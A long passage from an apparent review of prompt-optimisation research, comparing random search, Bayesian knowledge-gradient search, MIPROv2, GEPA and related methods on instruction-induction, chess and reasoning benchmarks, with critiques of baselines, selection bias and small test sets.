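Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, address a more basic question, whether the best prompt does better than guessing. People usually compare it with the expected accuracy of one random guesser, which is 50% when there are two possible answers. Yauney and Mimno compare the best of $t$ prompts with the best of $t$ guessers. If $F(k)$ is the probability that one guesser gets at most $k$ of $n$ questions right, the expected accuracy of the best guesser is

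$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=0}^{n} k\left[F(k)^t - F(k-1)^t\right]$$

With 100 questions and two possible answers, this maximum random baseline is 57.5% for ten prompts and about 60% for 30.

Yauney and Mimno tested 200 sets of demonstrations for each of six small language models on 16 tasks, with up to 200 questions per task. In 255 of 288 experiments, the best prompt beat the usual baseline, the accuracy expected from random guessing (50% when there are two choices). In 56 of those 255 (22%), it did not beat a stricter baseline, the best accuracy expected among 200 random guessers. They also used each baseline to predict whether the chosen prompt would beat guessing on held-out questions. Predictions from the usual baseline were correct slightly more often (82% versus 79%), but more of them were false positives.

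The formula assumes that the guessers are independent, but real prompts tend to make the same mistakes. Yauney and Mimno leave that dependence to future work. The baseline is also of little use when a model scores far above chance. If accuracy is around 80%, the relevant comparison is with the starting prompt, and the paired bootstrap is the better tool.

### Comparing search rules on a fresh test set

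Scoring the returned prompt on a test set not used in the search gives an unbiased estimate of its accuracy, so a search can't look better just because it tested many prompts on few questions. In Schneider and colleagues' experiments, for example, HbBoPs's lead over random search was less than half as large on the test questions as on the validation questions.

Testing the winning prompt on fresh questions does not improve the choice of prompt. If the search picked a mediocre prompt by luck, as in the MIPROv2 runs with 16 questions, the test score will be unbiased but low. Test scores are also noisy, and Hu and Tang estimate that detecting gains of a few points takes a few hundred questions. Repeating each search 20 times with the same test questions averages out luck in the search, but not in which questions were chosen for the test.

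Selection bias returns if researchers use the test scores to pick a winner. The optimisers in Marchenko and Somov's study never saw the test questions, but the best of the 36 test results on CivilComments was still selected by its test score. A paper that compares several search rules and highlights the best has the same bias. If five equally good rules each had an average test score with an independent standard error of one point, the highest score would average about 1.2 points above their common true value. Scores on a new test set also don't show whether a gain carries over to other models. Marchenko and Somov checked four significant gains on two other models, and none carried over.

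Sequential designs with a belief model may choose the winner better, because their predictions already discount lucky scores. In the worked update with two features, a first score of 70% became a prediction of 64%. If all prompts were tested on the same number of questions and the initial beliefs about them are equal and unrelated, this discount lowers the winner's score without changing which prompt wins. When prompts share features, the discount can change which prompt wins, because poor results for similar prompts lower the prediction for a lucky one. SOPL does not use this advantage, because it returns the instruction with the highest raw validation score. Choosing by prediction would also have a drawback, because each prediction is for a configuration, and one configuration can produce both good and bad instructions.

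## What the instruction-induction experiments found

APE, InstructZero, INSTINCT, TRIPLE and SOPL were all tested on tasks from a benchmark that Honovich and colleagues published in 2022. It contains 24 tasks, each of which a person could describe in a sentence.

| Area | Tasks | Example input | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | First letter, second letter, all letters, words starting with a given letter | cat | c a t |
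| Grammar | Plural, passive voice, negation | Time is finite | Time is not finite |
| Words | Antonym, synonym, rhyme, picking the animals from a list | won | lost |
| Knowledge and reasoning | Larger animal, cause of an event, common concept | guitars, pendulums, neutrinos | involve oscillations |
| Style | Formal rewriting | Please call once you get there | Please call upon your arrival |
| Numbers | Sum, difference, number in words | 32 22 | 10 |
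| Translation | German, Spanish, French | game | juego |
| Judging text | Sentiment, similarity of two sentences, sense of a word in two sentences | A man is smoking / A man is skating | 0 - definitely not |

For most tasks, a program converts the first sentence of the output to lower case and checks for an exact match. Some tasks have more lenient rules. A synonym counts if the expected word appears anywhere in the answer, and a rhyme counts if it belongs to the input's group of rhyming words. For formal rewriting and common concepts, the score measures how many words the answer shares with the reference. A score of 0.57 can therefore mean that 57% of answers were correct on one task and that the wording partly matched on another, and averages over tasks mix the two.

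In the original experiment, each model wrote 100 instructions per task, using five demonstrations for each, and InstructGPT carried out the instructions. InstructGPT's instructions averaged 43.6%, compared with 66.4% for instructions by people who had also seen five demonstrations. GPT-3, an earlier model of the same size that was not tuned to follow instructions, averaged 6.5%, and the smaller versions of InstructGPT stayed below 9%.

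An instruction can score well without describing the task. For the passive voice task, 98% of InstructGPT's instructions were to swap the subject and the object, which turns "The authors supported the scientist" into "The scientist supported the authors". GPT-3 often wrote only "The friend wrote the following output:", which, for unclear reasons, led InstructGPT to put many sentences into the passive. GPT-3's instructions scored higher on this task, so a search program that selects only by score would have kept them.

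### APE and its test of resampling

Honovich and colleagues averaged scores over all the instructions a model wrote, while Zhou and colleagues showed how much their program, APE, could gain by picking the best one. Using InstructGPT both to write instructions and to carry them out, with 50 candidates by default, APE matched or beat human-written instructions on all 24 tasks. Its interquartile mean, which leaves out the top and bottom quarters of the scores, was 0.810, against 0.749 for the human instructions. The comparison was demanding because Honovich and colleagues had checked the human instructions for correctness.

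In its standard form, APE is close to a random search. The model writes each instruction independently of the others and their scores, although the program drops weak candidates early. More candidates helped, but with diminishing returns, as one would expect from random search. Zhou and colleagues raised the number of candidates from 4 to 128 on six tasks, and the selected instruction reached human level at 64. They also found that accuracy predicted test performance better than the log probability of the correct answer, so they used accuracy by default.

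Zhou and colleagues then tried a simple sequential design. After each round, the program kept the best instructions and asked the model for variations on them. The pool as a whole improved for about three rounds, but its highest score tended to stay the same. On the six tasks they compared, this resampling helped slightly where ordinary APE had scored below human-written instructions and made little difference elsewhere, so they left it out of the standard method. Their result applies to rewriting good prompts and is weak evidence about searches that use a belief model to choose which prompts to test next.

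### InstructZero and its random arm

*InstructZero* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested such a search on the 24 tasks and eight more. Vicuna, an open model with 13 billion parameters, wrote the instructions, and ChatGPT answered the questions. The program used expected improvement to choose 25 soft prompts at a time for Vicuna, and scored each resulting instruction on 20 validation questions.

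Unlike SOPL, this experiment includes a random-search control, called Uniform, which used the same two models and drew the same total number of soft prompts at random. InstructZero scored at least as high as Uniform and APE on all 32 tasks, with ties on easy ones. Chen and colleagues report a gain of 20% or more on most tasks, but they show the scores only in a chart, so the average lead over random search is hard to determine precisely.

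Another of their tests suggests that the quality of the belief model matters. InstructZero's Gaussian process treats two tested soft prompts as similar if the resulting instructions lead ChatGPT to give similar answers. Chen and colleagues replaced this with a standard measure of the distance between soft prompts and reran ten tasks. The average score fell from 0.66 to 0.50. The standard measure did better only on unscrambling words, scoring 0.67 against 0.58, although the paper's list of final instructions gives the full method 0.67 on that task too.

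InstructZero had beaten APE on every task, but a later comparison did not reproduce that result. When Lin and colleagues ran both methods for their INSTINCT paper, APE scored higher on seven of the 20 harder tasks, InstructZero scored higher on 12, and both scored zero on the remaining one. InstructZero's score for listing a word's letters fell from perfect to 0.59. Chen and colleagues had attributed APE's weak results to ChatGPT not providing log probabilities. That explanation is doubtful, since Zhou and colleagues had already found accuracy to be a better guide than log probabilities for choosing prompts.

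### INSTINCT against evolutionary search

The INSTINCT study also used Vicuna to write instructions and ChatGPT to answer. It included two evolutionary methods, EvoPrompt and PromptBreeder. PromptBreeder improves both the prompts and the instructions it uses to rewrite them. Lin and colleagues ran 30 tasks three times each and highlighted the 20 on which at least one method scored below 0.8. The averages below come from their scores on those 20.

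| Method | Average test score | Average rank | Best or joint best |
|---|---|---|---|
| INSTINCT | 0.591 | 2.1 | 11 tasks |
| EvoPrompt | 0.572 | 2.25 | 8 tasks |
| PromptBreeder | 0.571 | 2.65 | 4 tasks |
| InstructZero | 0.536 | 3.2 | 3 tasks |
| APE | 0.466 | 3.8 | 3 tasks |

(The paper's text gives INSTINCT an average rank of 1.8, but the scores themselves produce 2.1.)

INSTINCT's two-point lead over EvoPrompt depends on the rhyming task, where INSTINCT scored 1.000 and EvoPrompt 0.613. Without that task, both methods average 0.57. The perfect score may also come from the model repeating its input, which would earn full marks if a word's rhyming group includes the word itself. InstructZero's best rhyming instruction in its own paper asked for a function that takes a word and returns "the output word", with no mention of rhyme, and scored 0.46.

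Changing what the prompt contained had a larger effect than changing the search method. INSTINCT's average score over the 20 tasks rose from 0.591 to 0.660 when Lin and colleagues added one demonstration after every instruction it tested. It rose to 0.607 when they added a demonstration only to the final instruction.

The INSTINCT experiments did not include random search, so they cannot show how much of the method's score came from its neural network. APE is the closest baseline to random search, but it generates instructions with ChatGPT, while INSTINCT uses Vicuna with a soft prompt.

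### The SOPL experiment

Wang and colleagues compared five methods at a much smaller budget, allowing each method as many model calls as 30 full evaluations require. GPT-3.5 wrote the prompts and answered the questions. They used the 13 of the 24 tasks on which the standard meta-prompt had produced validation scores that were below 80% and varied widely. They repeated each search 20 times, with new demonstrations and validation questions each time but the same test questions.

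Three of the methods used SOPL's five features and its regression, and differed only in whether they picked the next configuration by the knowledge gradient (KG), by Thompson sampling or greedily. The fourth, TRIPLE, had a pool of 30 candidate prompts. The fifth, EvoPrompt, kept a population of ten prompts and updated it by differential evolution, in which each new candidate combines a current member with differences between other members, and replaces that member if it scores higher. A language model does the combining, because prompts are text and cannot be added or subtracted like numbers.

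The table shows average test scores over the 13 tasks for three budgets.

| Method | 10 evaluations | 20 evaluations | 30 evaluations | KG's lead at 30, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOPL with KG | 0.5800 | 0.6174 | 0.6281 | |
| SOPL with Thompson sampling | 0.5696 | 0.5926 | 0.5948 | 3.3 |
| EvoPrompt | 0.5625 | 0.5776 | 0.5900 | 3.8 |
| SOPL with greedy choice | 0.5490 | 0.5757 | 0.5750 | 5.3 |
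| TRIPLE | 0.5333 | 0.5561 | 0.5609 | 6.7 |

KG had the highest average score at every budget, and its score after 20 evaluations was higher than any other method's after 30. KG also had the best average rank across the 13 tasks, 1.85, followed by Thompson sampling at 2.69.

KG led Thompson sampling by only one point after ten evaluations, but its lead later grew to 2.5 points and then 3.3. This pattern is plausible because KG relies on earlier scores, and ten scores provide little information about 50 unknown effects. Greedy choice stopped improving after 20 evaluations, which would happen if it kept selecting the same few configurations.

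With a population of ten, EvoPrompt needs a budget of ten evaluations just to score its starting prompts, so its first figure is probably the score of the best of ten unimproved prompts. The next 20 evaluations allow two rounds of new candidates, which added less than three points. Evolutionary methods usually run for longer, and Wang and colleagues write that earlier methods often assume many iterations. Their experiment tests EvoPrompt on a small budget and may understate what it can do on a larger one.

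They also tested early stopping, which ends a search when the best validation score has not improved for a set number of evaluations.

| Rule for choosing configurations | Stop after 10 without improvement | Average evaluations | Stop after 5 without improvement | Average evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KG | 0.6060 | 16.9 | 0.5711 | 8.5 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.5813 | 16.1 | 0.5488 | 8.2 |
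| Greedy choice | 0.5653 | 16.6 | 0.5389 | 8.4 |

With the more patient rule, KG used 44% fewer evaluations and lost 2.2 points. A fixed budget would have done just as well, although Wang and colleagues present early stopping as a promising way to save money. Linear interpolation between KG's scores at 10 and 20 evaluations gives 0.606 at 17 evaluations, the same score that KG achieved with early stopping. The same calculation for the other two rules gives slightly higher scores than they achieved with early stopping. Ten consecutive evaluations without improvement were apparently a poor sign that the search had finished.

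### How large the advantage is

Wang and colleagues report that KG improved on EvoPrompt by an average of 17.92% across 13 tasks. This average can be inflated by tasks with low starting scores, where a small gain is a large percentage. On the sentence similarity task, KG averaged 0.059. If EvoPrompt had scored 0.030 there, the gain of 2.9 points would be a 97% improvement and would add more than seven percentage points to the average. The same gain on the larger-animal task, where KG scored 0.921, would be an improvement of about 3%. The difference in mean score, 3.8 points or 6.47%, is a better summary.

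The paper reports no significance test, but its standard deviations allow a rough check. KG's lead of 3.3 points over Thompson sampling has a standard error of about 0.8 points, if the 20 repetitions are independent and Thompson sampling's variation is spread over the tasks in much the same way as KG's. The lead is therefore unlikely to be due to luck in the repetitions. This standard error does not cover the choice of test questions, which were the same every time, or the choice of tasks.

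The 13 tasks were picked for their low and variable scores, so they are the ones where a better search can help most. If all the methods had performed equally well on the other 11, KG's lead across all 24 tasks would be 1.8 points over Thompson sampling and 2.1 over EvoPrompt.

Several of the low scores probably reflect the form of the answers more than the model's ability. The sentence similarity task has six possible ratings, so random guessing would get about 17% right, nearly three times KG's score. On the task of judging whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, KG averaged 0.509, about what random guessing would achieve. With demonstrations as the only feature, the figure was 0.197. GPT-3.5 can hardly be that much worse than chance, so many of its answers must have been in a form the scoring program did not accept. The large gain from adding features on this task may mean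 only that the model more often answered "same" or "not the same" as required.

Some tasks also have very few questions. Honovich and colleagues had 32 examples of common concepts and 50 of cause and effect, and they set aside half of each for scoring instructions. SOPL appears to use those halves as its test sets. After it takes ten demonstrations from the rest, only six validation questions remain for common concepts and 15 for cause and effect. Even a full evaluation on these tasks therefore gives a noisy score, and much of the search consists of choosing among such scores.

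Comparisons between papers are even less reliable. Eleven of SOPL's tasks also appear among the 20 harder tasks in the INSTINCT study. On these, KG averaged 0.61 after 30 evaluations and INSTINCT averaged 0.55 after 165, but the difference comes from one task, writing the second letter of a word, where KG scored 0.97 and INSTINCT 0.10. On the other ten, INSTINCT leads by 0.60 to 0.58. The two studies also used different instruction writers, so even a consistent gap could not be attributed to the search rule alone.

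None of these experiments used a model from 2025 or 2026. SOPL appeared in November 2025 but used GPT-3.5, which dates from 2022. Search may improve results less on these tasks with a newer model that follows output formats more reliably. Such a model might still score below 100%, because the synonym task, for example, accepts only one of a word's possible synonyms.

### Where the knowledge gradient helped most

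KG's advantage varied across tasks. In the preprint, Wang and colleagues note that greedy choice slightly outperformed it on antonyms and formal rewriting, two of the easier tasks. To explain the differences, they scored 100 random configurations per task and calculated the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation of the scores divided by their mean). This measure of prompt sensitivity had a correlation of 0.89 with KG's percentage gain over Thompson sampling and 0.78 with its gain over greedy choice.

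These correlations overstate the evidence that a better search rule matters more where prompts differ more. The idea is plausible, since the choice of rule wouldn't matter if every configuration scored the same, but both quantities involve dividing by the task's typical score. When scores are low, a small standard deviation becomes a large coefficient of variation, and a small lead becomes a large percentage gain. Low-scoring tasks would therefore tend to rank high on both measures even if KG's lead in points were unrelated to sensitivity.

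Sampling error also raises the coefficient of variation more on hard tasks. If all configurations were equally good and the program scored each one on a separate sample of 100 questions, the coefficient would be about 0.44 on a task with 5% accuracy and 0.03 on a task with 90% accuracy. Shared questions would reduce both figures, but the hard task would still look far more sensitive. Correlating the standard deviation with KG's lead in points would be a fairer test, and Wang and colleagues already have the data for it.

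### The missing random arm

KG outperformed the other two sequential rules, Thompson sampling and greedy choice, in this setting. This is the cleanest result in the study because all three used the same features and regression. The experiment does not show whether any of them beats random search, because it has no arm that draws configurations at random from the same features.

TRIPLE comes closest to picking the best of a set of prompts by scoring them all, since it selects from a fixed pool without writing new prompts. With 30 candidates and enough calls for 30 full evaluations, it could test each candidate on an average of 100 questions. Its elimination rule could add little at that budget, since Shi and colleagues found almost no advantage from it at 30 questions per prompt. TRIPLE's score of 0.5609 is therefore roughly what fully evaluating 30 generated prompts and keeping the best would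 give.

TRIPLE's 30 prompts may have come from a different source than KG's. Shi and colleagues generated their pools in the style of APE, showing a model ten examples and asking for an instruction, at a high temperature to vary the results. Wang and colleagues state that they followed Shi and colleagues in using a pool of 30, but not whether the meta-prompts behind it included the roles, tones and other features available to KG. If they did not, the richer features could account for the whole gap of 6.7 points, since going from demonstrations alone to all five features added nine points in SOPL's own feature comparison. The pool was also far smaller than the roughly 160 prompts that successive halving can screen on this budget, so the experiment did not test TRIPLE's main strength, which is screening large pools.

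Thompson sampling normally draws its first configuration at random, and with 50 unknown effects its later choices probably remain fairly random for much of a 30-evaluation search. Its score of 0.5948 may therefore be a better guess than TRIPLE's 0.5609 at what random search would achieve with SOPL's features. On that guess, KG's advantage over random search would be around three points. It could be larger if Thompson sampling's later choices were better than random ones, or smaller if misleading early results made them worse.

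A random arm would measure how much of SOPL's lead over TRIPLE comes from KG. If 30 random configurations averaged 0.60, most of the lead would come from describing prompts by a richer set of features, and KG would add just under three points. Someone could then write down a good list of features, test 30 random combinations at the same time and skip the regression. If the random configurations averaged 0.56, nearly all of the lead would be due to KG, and waiting for each score before choosing the next prompt would add nearly seven points.

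Wang and colleagues may already have most of the data needed to estimate how random search would perform with 30 configurations, because they scored 100 random configurations for each task. They could repeatedly draw 30 of the 100 at random, pick the one with the highest validation score, and run its stored instruction on the test set. About 98% of such draws include at least one of the ten highest-scoring configurations, so testing those ten instructions for each task would cover nearly all draws. That would take at most 13,000 model calls, about 2% of what KG's 20 repetitions on 13 tasks needed.

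If the 100 scores for a task all come from one set of validation questions, the shortcut's result would depend on that set, whereas KG's average covers 20 different sets. Running 20 new random searches per task would remove this problem but would add another arm to the experiment.

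## Prompt search on recent models

Most of the experiments described so far used models from 2022 to 2024, and the best search method for GPT-3.5 may not be the best for newer models. The studies of newer models below do not include the knowledge gradient. The closest method they test is MIPROv2, which also uses a statistical model of earlier scores to choose the next prompt. Several studies compare it with some form of random search.

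### Random search and MIPROv2

Lesort and colleagues ran six search methods on eight models, using chess puzzles. Each model received a position, a list of the legal moves and a one-sentence instruction to find the best move. Each puzzle needs one to five moves and counted as solved only if the model found all of them. The searches used 559 training puzzles, and the researchers tested each returned prompt on 559 others. They repeated every search three times.

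Random search left the original instruction unchanged, tried 16 randomly chosen sets of solved puzzles as demonstrations, and kept the set with the best score. MIPROv2 tried about 27 combinations of a rewritten instruction and a set of demonstrations. In GEPA and SIMBA, a model also read some failed attempts before changing the prompt. The table shows the average percentage of test puzzles solved.

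| Model | Starting prompt | Random search | MIPROv2 | GEPA | SIMBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 5.8 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Jev 1.13 | 7.3 | 8.8 | 8.6 | 9.3 | n/a |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 8.5 | 9.8 | 8.2 | 10.4 | 9.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.6 | 11.2 | 10.6 | 12.3 | 11.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.5 | 14.9 | 14.5 | 16.3 | 15.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 26.3 | 33.2 | 33.0 | 27.0 | 33.9 |
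| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.7 | 31.7 | 30.1 | 31.5 | 31.7 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor | 31.9 | 30.6 | 29.9 | 32.2 | 32.7 |

(With Luna, random search and SIMBA returned the starting prompt every time. SIMBA does not work with Jev, which picks a move from the list instead of writing text.)

Random search matched or beat MIPROv2 on every model, with an average lead of 0.7 points. Most of the individual leads are small enough to be noise. The clearest is 1.6 points on Qwen, about five times its standard error across searches. On Luna, random search scored higher only because it kept the original prompt, while MIPROv2 made the prompt slightly worse.

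The two methods changed different parts of the prompt, so these results don't show that random choices are better than choices guided by a belief model. Random search could add up to 16 demonstrations and MIPROv2 only four, so most of random search's prompts were at least three times as long. Lesort and colleagues ran each method with its recommended settings rather than equal budgets. MIPROv2 had more trials, so its lower scores were not due to having too few.

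Aali and colleagues compared the two methods on more equal terms, with 16 trials for random search, 13 for MIPROv2 and at most three demonstrations for both. The six models they tested date from May 2024 to August 2025. Over seven benchmarks, random search averaged 66.5% and MIPROv2 66.2%, about the same as asking for step-by-step reasoning without search. Most of the gap between the two searches comes from one result on MMLU-Pro, where MIPROv2's prompt for Llama 3.3 70B scored 56.5%, 12 points below random search's prompt and eight below the standard one. The validation set for that benchmark had only 35 questions, so a lucky score could easily have determined which prompt MIPROv2 returned.

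An older study, *A Comparative Study of DSPy Teleprompter Algorithms* (Sarmah, Tiwari and colleagues, 2024), compared random and guided search over the same part of the prompt, the demonstrations. The task was for GPT-4o to judge whether answers were faithful to a document. Random search reached 84.0% accuracy. Search guided by Optuna, a tool that uses earlier results to choose the next trial, reached 85.6%, a difference of six of the 375 test items. Each method tried only three candidates, so Optuna had almost no earlier results to use.

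### Which models still gain

Four of the eight chess models improved significantly with at least one method. For Jev, Qwen and DeepSeek, the best average gain was about two points, or 10 to 11 more puzzles out of 559. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite gained 7.6 points, or 42 puzzles. Without that model, random search's average gain over the starting prompt falls from 0.9 points to 0.1, while GEPA's stays at 0.9.

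Lesort and colleagues compared changed prompts with the starting prompt 43 times without correcting for the number of comparisons. This is a lenient test, and about two comparisons would have looked significant by chance. Fourteen comparisons were significant, so some of the gains are probably real. The best of the six methods will still look somewhat better than it is, for the same reason that the best of Marchenko and Somov's 36 prompts did.

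GPT-4o Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Luna and Muse Spark showed no significant gain from any method. GPT-4o Mini solved about 5% or 6% of the puzzles whatever the prompt, so the task was probably too hard for it. Luna and Muse Spark started with the highest scores, and both write long answers before they choose a move. Demonstrations tended to lower their scores. Luna's score fell from 31.7% to 23.2% with a method that adds demonstrations without comparing different sets. The demonstrations showed a position and a move without any reasoning, which may have led the model to reason less.

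Aali and colleagues also found that some models gained much more from prompting than others. Qwen3 4B, the smallest, gained 12.6 points from its best prompting method, while o3 Mini, the only reasoning model, gained 2.3.

Prompt search can change which model looks best because some models gain more from it than others. In the chess study, Flash Lite started more than five points behind Luna and Muse Spark but overtook both when each model used its best prompt. Rankings also changed in Aali and colleagues' study, but o3 Mini kept the best average rank.

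Sadjoli and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.23 between model rankings before and after optimisation, which means that roughly four of the ten pairs formed by the five models changed order. The size of the change depended on the task. The correlation was 0.95 for sorting requests to a digital assistant, because optimisation hardly affected any model, but −0.40 for answering questions as a product consultant, where most pairs swapped places. On three public datasets, the average correlation was 0.36 when the search chose demonstrations as well as instructions, compared with 0.13 for instructions alone. All five models dated from 2024, and the study did not cover recent reasoning models.

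### How GEPA uses written feedback

A validation score of 71% shows how good a prompt was but not why the model got the other questions wrong. SOPL and random search use only scores, and MIPROv2 also relies on them to choose its next trial. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) has a language model read the wrong answers to improve the prompt, as a person would. GEPA can improve systems that call a model several times per question, with a separate prompt for each step, so its budget is measured in runs of the whole system.

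1. GEPA picks a prompt from its pool, which at first holds only the starting prompt.
2. It runs the system on a small batch of training questions, three in the chess study. It records the model's reasoning, its outputs and any written feedback from the scoring program, such as a compiler's error message or a list of unmet requirements.
3. A language model reads the prompt along with these records, works out what went wrong, and writes a new version.
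4. GEPA tests the new version on the same batch. If the score improves, it runs the new version on the whole validation set and adds it to the pool.
5. When the budget runs out, it returns the prompt with the highest average validation score.

One of the tasks was HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. The starting prompt for the second search step named only the model's input and output fields. GEPA's version instructed the model to search for what the first step had missed. For instance, if the first search found the population of a small parish but the question was about the surrounding region, the model should search for the region. This advice would not have appeared in a list of tones and roles, and GEPA could not have derived it from a score alone.

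GEPA chooses which prompt to revise by recording which prompts did best on each validation question. It removes any prompt that another matches or beats on every question, then picks among the rest, favouring those that did best on more questions. A prompt with a mediocre average can therefore stay in the pool because it solves a question that the others miss. On four tasks with Qwen3 8B, this rule raised the average score from 48.8 to 61.3, while always revising the prompt with the highest average raised it to 54.9. Greedy choice over prompt features can get stuck in the same way as always revising the current best prompt.

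Over six tasks, GEPA raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score from 53.0 to 65.2, while MIPROv2 raised it to 58.7. GEPA raised Qwen3 8B's average from 45.2 to 54.9, while MIPROv2 raised it to 47.8. GEPA used an average of 3,936 runs per task, most of them to score prompts on the validation set. On the chess puzzles, however, GEPA raised Flash Lite's score by only 0.7 points, while the methods that could add demonstrations raised it by six to eight.

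Dumitrescu, Rusu and colleagues (2026), in *Simplicity is Enough*, measured the value of the feedback more directly. Their method, ReAPO, uses a single AI agent that tests a prompt, examines the worst answers and revises the prompt, usually over five rounds. In one experiment, they showed the agent only the average score. The table shows test scores with GPT-5 as the agent and GPT-4.1 Mini answering the questions.

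| Task | Starting prompt | Agent sees only average scores | Agent sees answers and reasoning too |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 39.3 | 66.8 | 68.2 |
| Writing database queries | 70.7 | 76.5 | 77.1 |
| Looking up insurance claims | 66.6 | 90.2 | 97.8 |
| Scheduling meetings | 51.4 | 36.1 | 71.1 |
| Routing customer requests | 79.8 | 72.3 | 76.3 |

On HotpotQA and database queries, GPT-5 needed little feedback beyond the score. Dumitrescu and colleagues suggest that its training had already covered these kinds of task, so it could write good advice without seeing any mistakes. On scheduling, an in-house business task, the extra feedback added 35 points. GPT-4.1 Mini, a weaker agent, needed the extra feedback even on HotpotQA, where the full version reached 68.5 and the score-only version returned the starting prompt.

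The experiment shows how much information a search can lose by reducing each evaluation to one number. Less is lost when the scoring program returns only right or wrong and the answers contain no reasoning. The experiment does not show how well the knowledge gradient would have performed, because the score-only agent had no belief model and only a handful of scores.

### Simpler searches against GEPA

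Reading failures is only one part of GEPA, and a simpler search might find equally good prompts. *Simplicity Goes Far* tested one that draws a few demonstrations at random, has a model write a prompt from them and scores the prompt on a sample of validation questions. It repeats these steps and keeps the best prompt. The scores don't affect what it tries next, so it is a random search over model-written prompts. On HotpotQA, it tested 20 prompts on 50 questions each, a smaller budget than SOPL's. The table gives average test scores over the six tasks from the GEPA study.

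| Method | GPT-4.1 Mini | Qwen3 8B | Average runs per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 50.2 | 51.1 | none |
| MIPROv2 | 56.9 | 57.6 | 3,936 |
| GEPA | 61.1 | 62.5 | 3,936 |
| Random demonstrations | 61.1 | 62.1 | 1,761 |

The random search beat MIPROv2 by about four points on both models and roughly tied with GEPA, though the results against GEPA varied by task. With GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA led by 6.0 points on HotpotQA and 4.7 on a set of maths problems. The random search led by 4.0 points on PUPA, where the system must keep private details out of a request to another model, and by 5.0 on HoVer, a fact-checking task.

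On HoVer, the first random search with GPT-4.1 Mini scored 45.7% after 620 runs, so *Simplicity Goes Far* reports a longer search, which scored 54.7% after 7,068 runs. With the first result, random search would have averaged 59.6% across tasks, 1.5 points behind GEPA, using fewer than 700 runs per task. Random search therefore still seems to perform well for the number of runs it needs.

These comparisons rest on single searches and some very small tests. AIME 2025, one of the six tasks, has only 30 problems. Agrawal and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 Mini scores 49.3% on it with the starting prompt, while the audit reports 40.0%. That difference is almost as large as the gain from GEPA in either study.

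The random search also suffered from small validation sets. On IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, the prompt chosen for GPT-4.1 Mini scored 96.7% on 30 validation questions and 51.5% on the test. If the search had picked the top scorer from 20 equally good prompts, luck would explain only about 17 points of that gap, so the test questions must also have been harder. On the maths problems, a search three times as long raised the validation score but lowered the test score.

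The audit also included Gemma 1.1 7B, an older model, on the instruction-induction tasks. A method that trained the prompt writer by reinforcement learning averaged 48.7%, compared with 44.3% for random search. Random search nearly matched the trained method, at 48.6%, when it ran about three times as long and made more evaluations.

ReAPO also roughly matched GEPA with fewer evaluations. When GPT-4.1 Mini both wrote the prompts and answered the questions, the two methods' confidence intervals overlapped on five of the six tasks, and GEPA led on the sixth, PUPA. Optimisation cost $17.40 in total for ReAPO and $64.50 for GEPA. Dumitrescu and colleagues work for UiPath, which sells AI agents. They reused prompts published by GEPA's developers and ran them five times on the test questions, so GEPA's intervals do not include variation between searches.

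GEPA does worst when the budget is very small. In *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave six methods 250 model calls each, the equivalent of two and a half full evaluations in SOPL. They ran three searches for each combination of five recent open models and seven benchmarks, for a total of 105 searches per method.

| Method | Average test score | Searches that changed the prompt | Changed prompts more than a point worse |
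|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 59.0 | none | none |
| GrIPS | 59.8 | 88 | 22% |
| GEPA | 59.9 | 15 | 7% |
| MIPROv2 | 61.0 | 105 | 27% |
| aPSF | 61.2 | 105 | 30% |
| OPRO | 61.5 | 80 | 15% |
| BudgetAPO | 63.5 | 91 | 13% |

GEPA's first pass over the validation set can use several hundred calls, so it often ran out of budget before it could replace the starting prompt. MIPROv2 always changed the prompt, but more than a quarter of its prompts were clearly worse. BudgetAPO, the researchers' own method, first uses 16 calls to estimate $\sigma$, the standard deviation of scores between questions. It then tests every prompt on the same $(\sigma/0.1)^2$ questions, with a minimum of ten and a maximum of 30. A model reads up to three failures and writes two new versions of the prompt, and BudgetAPO keeps a version only if it scores higher than the current prompt.

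BudgetAPO came first on all five models, but the second-place method varied by model. Rankings also varied between studies. MIPROv2 beat GEPA here but lost to it in the GEPA paper and the audit, where both had thousands of runs. Liu and colleagues did not include random search, which could have tested ten prompts on 25 questions each.

### Reasoning models and null results

The strongest case against prompt search comes from recent reasoning models. *Compile as Hypothesis* (Yang and Li, 2026) tested several methods on Qwen3.8 Flash and GPT-6. Its structured search, like SOPL, describes a prompt by separate parts, such as its role, demonstrations and output format, but changes them with an evolutionary algorithm. Starting from the plain prompt, this search changed Qwen's average scores on three business and maths tasks by at most 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. GEPA raised the score on one of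 them, a financial analysis task, by only 0.002.

Searches that started from a prompt built on rules about the model's weaknesses gave worse results than not searching. On the financial task, several of them ended with scores near 0.13, while the plain prompt scored 0.67.

Yang and Li used five examples to develop prompts, eight to choose between them and 20 to test the winner. A search with so little data could miss a useful change, and a 20-example test cannot reliably detect a gain of a few points. In their larger test, on 190 difficult science questions from GPQA-Diamond, five ways of prompting scored between 85.3% and 86.8%, and GEPA ran for 28 rounds without accepting a rewrite. This is better evidence that no large gain was available, although the standard error of each score is still about 2.5 points.

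Yang and Li attribute the null results to limits on the score that a prompt cannot change. A prompt can correct a misunderstanding about the format or procedure, but it cannot supply knowledge that neither the model nor the prompt writer has. It also cannot help if the answer does not fit within the length limit. When they limited answers to 150 tokens, all six ways of optimising the prompt left the score at the minimum. The model already solved all 60 problems in a set from recent maths competitions, so no prompt could improve that result.

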